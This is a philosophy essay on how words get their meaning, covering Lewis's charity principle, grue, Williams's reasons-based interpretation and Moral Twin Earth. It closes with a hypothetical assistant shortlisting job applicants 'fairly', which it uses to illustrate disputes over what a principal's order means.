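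This version of the principle contains no "ought". It describes a similarity between Karl and us, so if we expect emeralds to stay green, he probably does too. But it takes our own beliefs for granted. If someone reinterprets everybody at once, so that we all expect emeralds to be grue, Karl still resembles us, and the principle doesn't exclude this interpretation.

It also matters who "we" are. A community that expected emeralds to turn blue could apply the same principle and conclude that Karl expected it too. Lewis could avoid this by specifying how human beings actually form beliefs as the standard, but someone could then ask why that standard should determine what Karl thinks.

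If "reasonable" is normative, neither problem arises. Given the emeralds people have seen, everyone ought to expect green ones, no matter who is interpreting them. The drawback is that a theory of meaning then depends on facts about what people ought to believe.

Liebesman, in *The Normativity of Meaning*, considers an argument that such a theory still wouldn't make meaning normative in any interesting sense, because norms guide action and nobody acts on a fact like "These remarks would be rational if 'dog' meant dog." He replies that people worry about norms because they doubt that norms have a place in a scientific picture of the world. If rationality is suspect for that reason, it remains suspect even when a theory doesn't use it to guide action.

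Liebesman also suggests a way to defend charity without making it part of the definition of belief. We could prefer interpretations that make people reasonable because those interpretations explain more. Suppose a woman says "It is raining" when her evidence supports rain but not the claim that cheese is falling from the sky. If her sentence is about rain, her evidence explains why she said it, since she would have kept quiet without it. If the sentence is about cheese, we have no such explanation.

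This works well for cheese but not for grue. Suppose a woman who has seen many green emeralds says "All emeralds are green", and she wouldn't have said it if they had been red. This is true whether her word "green" means green or grue. To favor green, we have to add that her evidence supports the belief that all emeralds are green and not the belief that all emeralds are grue, and "supports" looks normative again.

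### Interpreting people as responding to reasons

In *Normative Reference Magnets*, Williams (2018) accepts the normative reading and builds a theory on it. He starts with a weaker theory that requires only structural rationality. A person's degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability and change with the evidence in the standard way, and her choices must serve her desires. These conditions constrain how her attitudes fit together but not what they are about. Someone could meet them all and still want a saucer of mud for its own sake, not care what happens to her on any future Tuesday, or conclude from an ordinary day that the world will explode tomorrow.

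Williams's substantive radical interpretation therefore adds the condition that the correct interpretation is the one on which the person is most responsive to the reasons there are. Neither the person's own opinion nor the interpreter's determines what counts as a reason.

Suppose she has searched systematically and found 500 emeralds, all of them green. If this gives her a reason to believe that all emeralds are green and no reason to believe that they are all grue, then interpreting her as believing that they are all green makes her more reasonable. Other things being equal, that interpretation is correct. Subjective Bayesians deny the premise. They think that people may start with any consistent probabilities, so they don't regard someone who expects grue emeralds as less reasonable. On this theory, therefore, what "green" means depends on a disputed question about evidence.

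Naturalness can still matter indirectly. If we have more reason to generalise about natural properties, the words we use for generalising will tend to stand for them. Williams calls this assumption contentious. An advantage of his account is that naturalness affects only words used this way. People who learn the word "grue" in a philosophy class don't use it to predict the colours of emeralds. That is sensible if the word means grue, but it would be unreasonable if the word meant green. Lewis had to say that usage outweighs naturalness in this case, whereas on Williams's theory naturalness doesn't favour reading "grue" as green.

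Williams takes for granted what people's experiences and actions are about, whereas Lewis tried to derive everything about Karl from physical facts. It is also unclear whether reasons could exclude a permuted scheme. If a belief's content is just the circumstances in which it is true, a person has exactly the same beliefs under the permuted scheme as under the ordinary one, so she is equally reasonable under both. A defender of Williams's view would have to argue that thinking in terms of rabbits is more reasonable than thinking in terms of their permuted counterparts, even when the resulting beliefs are true in the same circumstances.

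### Moral Twin Earth

The main test of the theory is the word "wrong". In the early 1990s, the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons described a planet called Moral Twin Earth, whose inhabitants use moral words for the same purposes as we do but apply them by a different standard. Williams's version has two communities, Utilitas and Kantopia. People in Utilitas blame anyone who fails to produce as much pleasure as possible, while people in Kantopia blame anyone who acts in a way that they couldn't will as a general law. A Kantopian says it is wrong to kill one innocent person to save many, and a visitor from Utilitas disagrees.

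Many philosophers think the two communities disagree, unlike a Londoner and a Texan who argue about whether a ball is a football but mean different things by "football". If so, "wrong" must refer to the same property in both communities, even though they apply it to different acts. An interpreter who only tried to make each community's statements true would give the word two meanings and so would find no disagreement.

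Some philosophers reject the intuition, and Williams says they can treat his explanation as an argument against his theory, because the theory implies that the two communities are talking about the same thing.

### From blame to wrongness

Williams starts from how people use the word. In both communities, people blame someone they judge to have done wrong, unless she has an excuse, and don't blame someone they judge not to have done wrong. He supposes that Kantopia has the right moral theory, so that the wrong acts are the ones that violate Kant's categorical imperative, but his argument takes the same form if another theory is right.

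His example is Sally, who believes that acts are wrong when they fail to maximise pleasure. She judges that Harry did wrong by cheating in his exams, and blames him. She judges that he did nothing wrong by voting tactically, and doesn't blame him for that. The correct interpretation of her word "wrong" makes her as responsive to reasons as possible. Williams assumes that to do this, it must make the best sense of how her judgements lead her to blame people or stop her from blaming them. He then needs four moral premises about how a reasonable person would respond:

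1. If she judged that Harry's cheating was wrong and that he had no excuse, she would blame him for it.
2. No other judgement about the cheating would directly make her blame him, unless it implied that the cheating was wrong.
3. If she judged that his tactical voting wasn't wrong, she wouldn't blame him for it.
4. Judging that the voting lacked some other feature wouldn't directly stop her from blaming him, unless this implied that the voting wasn't wrong.

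By the first two premises, Sally is reasonable only if her word stands for something that implies wrongness. This excludes failing to maximise pleasure, because some acts that fail to maximise pleasure aren't wrong. The last two premises exclude narrower properties that the first two allow, such as deceiving people for one's own benefit. Even if Harry's vote deceived nobody, it might have been wrong in some other way, so the absence of deceit wouldn't be a good enough reason not to blame him. Sally's word must therefore stand for something that both implies wrongness and is implied by it, and only wrongness itself fits.

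The word "directly" is needed because Sally does blame people because their acts fail to maximise pleasure, but only after inferring that the acts were wrong. Williams extends the result to both communities by generalising the premises to cover any person and any act. "Wrong" then refers to wrongness in Utilitas as well as in Kantopia, and the citizens of Utilitas are mistaken about which acts are wrong.

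A utilitarian could use the argument's premises to conclude that Kantopia is the one making the mistake, so the argument doesn't show that Kantopia has the better morality. It also assumes that everyone has moral reasons, whatever their aims. The philosophers Peter Railton and Richard Boyd think that moral reasons depend on aims that are deeply rooted in human nature. If they are right, Williams can show only that "wrong" has the same reference for people who share the relevant aim.

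### Mistaken, confused and depraved

The assumption about blame can fail. Williams imagines another woman, Suzy, who moves straight from "That act didn't maximise pleasure" to "That act was wrong" and would never give up this habit. Sally reached her view by thinking about cases and arguing with people she trusted, so she is reasonable but mistaken. Suzy's habit has no such support. If her word "wrong" stands for wrongness, she forms her judgements unreasonably, and if it stands for failing to maximise pleasure, she blames people unreasonably. Neither interpretation is clearly better, and Williams accepts that her word doesn't definitely refer to wrongness.

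That seems fair to say about Suzy, but a lot then depends on a subtle difference, since she and Sally may blame the same people. A referee for the journal pointed out that critics could deny that this difference affects how reasonable the two women are. Critics could also say that people's intuitions about Moral Twin Earth don't depend on it. The story of Utilitas doesn't specify which woman its citizens resemble, although Williams assumes they are like Sally.

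Sarpek is a more extreme case. His moral code is all about honour, and he blames Theresa for being kind. If his upbringing and experience made his opinions reasonable for him to hold, he is like Sally, talking about wrongness but terribly mistaken about it. If nobody could reasonably hold such opinions, he may be more like Suzy, and his word may not definitely refer to wrongness. Williams leaves it to moral theory to decide between these descriptions. Oddly, the worse someone's moral reasoning is, the less clear it is that he and his critics disagree about morality.

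### Wrongness as a magnet

In 2016, Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson used reference magnetism to give a different explanation of Moral Twin Earth. They counted the basic properties of any serious science as perfectly natural and argued that moral theory was such a science. This makes moral permissibility as eligible as a referent can be. If an interpreter took the moral words of people in Utilitas to be about pleasure, more of what those people say would be true. But according to Dunaway and McPherson, this advantage is too small to outweigh the loss of eligibility.

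Williams replies with the example of a community of egoists, who think the right act is always the one that best serves the agent's own interests. Serving one's own interests may be a basic property in economics or psychology. If so, it is just as eligible as moral permissibility, and it fits what the egoists say much better. Their word "wrong" would then mean "against one's own interests", so someone who told them that selfishness was wrong would not be contradicting them. Williams argues that, whatever makes moral properties eligible, some other property of actions will probably be eligible too, and a community could mistake it for the moral one.

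Dunaway and McPherson could insist that moral properties are more eligible than all others. They would then have to explain why this helps "wrong" refer to wrongness without also drawing words from economics to moral properties. The obvious explanation is that people use "wrong" to decide whom to blame, but that is the starting point of Williams's theory, on which wrongness is a magnet only for words that people use in that way.

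### "Treat the applicants fairly"

Suppose the rabbits' owner advertises a summer job looking after them and receives 40 applications. She tells the assistant, "Treat the applicants fairly, and give me a shortlist of five." The assistant scores everyone by the same criteria, one of which is references. Nadia has spent the last three years nursing her father, so she has no references and comes ninth. The owner thinks it is unfair to hold this against her, but the assistant thinks an exception would be unfair to everyone else.

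If the meaning of "fair" depends only on how each person uses it, the two of them have different standards and don't really disagree. The order uses "fair" in the principal's sense, so the assistant should add Nadia to the list.

On Dunaway and McPherson's approach, both of them may be referring to the same property, if moral theory has a basic property close enough to how each of them uses the word. If this property requires making allowances for people in Nadia's position, the assistant is wrong about what fairness requires. But the egoist problem could arise here too. If applying the same rule to everyone is a basic notion in some other serious field, such as statistics, it may be just as eligible and fit the assistant's usage better. The assistant's "fair" would then mean only that, and its shortlist would be "fair" in its own sense.

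Williams doesn't discuss fairness, but we can apply his method by asking what each of them does after judging that someone has been treated unfairly. Suppose both conclude that the person deserves a second look. If a reasonable person would respond this way to unfairness and to nothing else, then both are talking about real unfairness, so they disagree about Nadia and at least one of them is mistaken.

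The "nothing else" is doubtful, however, because an applicant whose form went into the spam folder also deserves a second look, though perhaps nobody treated her unfairly. We would need a response more specific to unfairness, such as resentment on behalf of the person treated unfairly. Some assistants may not have such a response. An AI system that has only learned to label shortlists "fair" when people approve of them does nothing with the label that would tie it to fairness. Its word could still refer to fairness by deference to the people it learned from, but Williams's argument wouldn't explain why.

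If the principal's word refers to real fairness, the order may require something she wouldn't have chosen. Suppose scoring everyone by the same rule is in fact fair and making an exception isn't. Then the assistant must leave Nadia out to carry out the order, even if adding her would please the principal. This is easier to accept than the idea that everyone is wrong about the borders of Europe, because people who ask for fairness often want to know if their own idea of it is mistaken. But the assistant could be mistaken too, so it should show the principal the list and explain why Nadia isn't on it. It can then include whomever the principal chooses, although her choice won't make the list fair.

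### Knowing what is fair and deciding what to do

Suppose everyone agreed about what fairness was and something ensured that the word "fair" always referred to it. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that knowing facts of this kind would still not settle what to do. He is willing to grant the claim in Timothy Williamson's book that people know many truths about value and that these truths don't depend on what anyone thinks. He also accepts Williamson's view that there are a great many properties. So besides what we ought to do, there is what we "ought-twin" to do, which a different community might consult when making decisions.

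A visitor to that community could know all the facts about both. In the same way, the principal might know that leaving Nadia out is fair but not "fair-twin", and still wonder which standard to follow. Telling her that her own word "fair" refers to the first wouldn't help. As Clarke-Doane says, even an omniscient expert on language couldn't make the decision for her by telling her what her words pick out.

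Adding that fairness is more natural than fairness-twin wouldn't help either. Clarke-Doane borrows an example from the philosopher Matti Eklund about two communities that call different foods "tasty". Suppose one community's word picks out a more natural property, because all the foods that community likes contain the same chemical element. Nobody would conclude that its members had better taste. If someone claims that being natural is a reason to follow a standard, the other community can claim that its own standard is "natural-twin".

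A realist could say that there is no gap, because knowing what one ought to do already settles what to do. Clarke-Doane asks what "settles" means here. If it describes a fact, there is a rival fact about what "settles-twin" what to do. If it expresses a commitment, the commitment ended the deliberation, not the knowledge. He thinks the difficulty is avoided only by those non-cognitivists who hold that asking what one ought to do just is asking what to do, and that the answer is an intention, not a belief about a fact. A person can only do one thing at a time, so forming an intention does settle what to do.

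A realist can reply that we obviously should do what we ought to do, and that no further question remains, only a choice that someone hasn't yet made. Clarke-Doane could agree, because his point is that the facts don't settle the choice. His argument doesn't affect Williams's account of what "wrong" refers to, but it shows that a principal who solved the problem of reference would still have to choose which standards to adopt.

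An assistant that has decided to follow the order is in an easier position, because the principal asked for fairness, not fairness-twin. It may not need a theory of fairness, either. Clarke-Doane points out that someone who sees a child drowning has to know that the child is in danger and that she can help, but not that helping would be good. The assistant would probably learn more by finding out why Nadia has no references than by trying to define "fair".

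Clarke-Doane's device also applies to Williams's theory. If there are "reasons-twin" as well as reasons, an interpreter could look for the interpretation that makes people most responsive to reasons-twin. Sally's word might then refer to "wrongness-twin". Williams could reply, as Lewis did to Putnam, that describing a rival constraint doesn't make it the one that determines what words mean. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why reasons have this role and reasons-twin don't. Sandy had the same difficulty explaining to Cate why meaning should follow natural properties rather than their permuted counterparts.

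### What if there are no normative facts?

Williams acknowledges his assumption that some acts really have the property of being wrong. Error theorists deny this because they think moral statements are attempts to describe facts of a kind that doesn't exist. If they are right only about morality, people can still have reasons to expect green emeralds, so Williams's theory can still explain why "green" means green. But "wrong" would have no property to refer to, and the first of his four premises would no longer explain anything.

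The more extreme view is that there are no reasons of any kind, including reasons to believe things. Its effects vary from one theory of meaning to another:

| Theory | What chooses between meanings | If there are no normative facts at all |
|---|---|---|
| Causal theory | What caused people to use the word | Unaffected |
| Lewis's eligibility | Naturalness and fit with usage | Unaffected |
| Lewis's charity, as similarity to us | How we form beliefs and desires | Unaffected, though it still takes our own beliefs for granted |
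| Dunaway and McPherson's magnetism | Naturalness, including that of moral properties | Works for "green" but not for "wrong" |
| Williams's theory | Responsiveness to reasons | Works for neither |

In the last case, no interpretation would make people more responsive to reasons than any other interpretation would. The structural conditions might still apply, because they can describe patterns among beliefs without implying that anyone ought to have them. But they also allow interpretations on which people expect emeralds to be grue.

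The case for measuring Lewis's eligibility by naturalness, rather than by Cate's permuted properties, relied on Sider's claim that it is *better* to believe truths in terms that match the world's structure. If nothing is better to believe than anything else, eligibility would lose this defence, though naturalness could still fix what words mean.

Non-cognitivists also deny that there are normative facts, at least of the kind that realists believe in, but they still talk about reasons. Williams says that his account is compatible with their view, as long as they don't offer that view as a competing theory of what determines meaning. It might trouble them, though, that if calling something a reason expresses an attitude, then saying that Karl means green by "green" presumably does too.

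An error theorist who thinks there are no reasons at all would do better to reject Williams's theory than to accept that nothing makes "green" mean green rather than grue. Someone who is sure that "green" means green could instead argue that there must be reasons, because meaning depends on them. But this argument would persuade only people who already prefer Williams's theory to one that doesn't need norms, such as Lewis's.

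Even the milder view, which denies only moral facts, would create a problem for the principal's order. If "fairly" can refer only to real fairness, and there is no such thing, the assistant can't carry out the order whether or not it shortlists Nadia. If the word can refer to a standard that people actually use, the principal's own is the obvious candidate, and Nadia goes on the shortlist.
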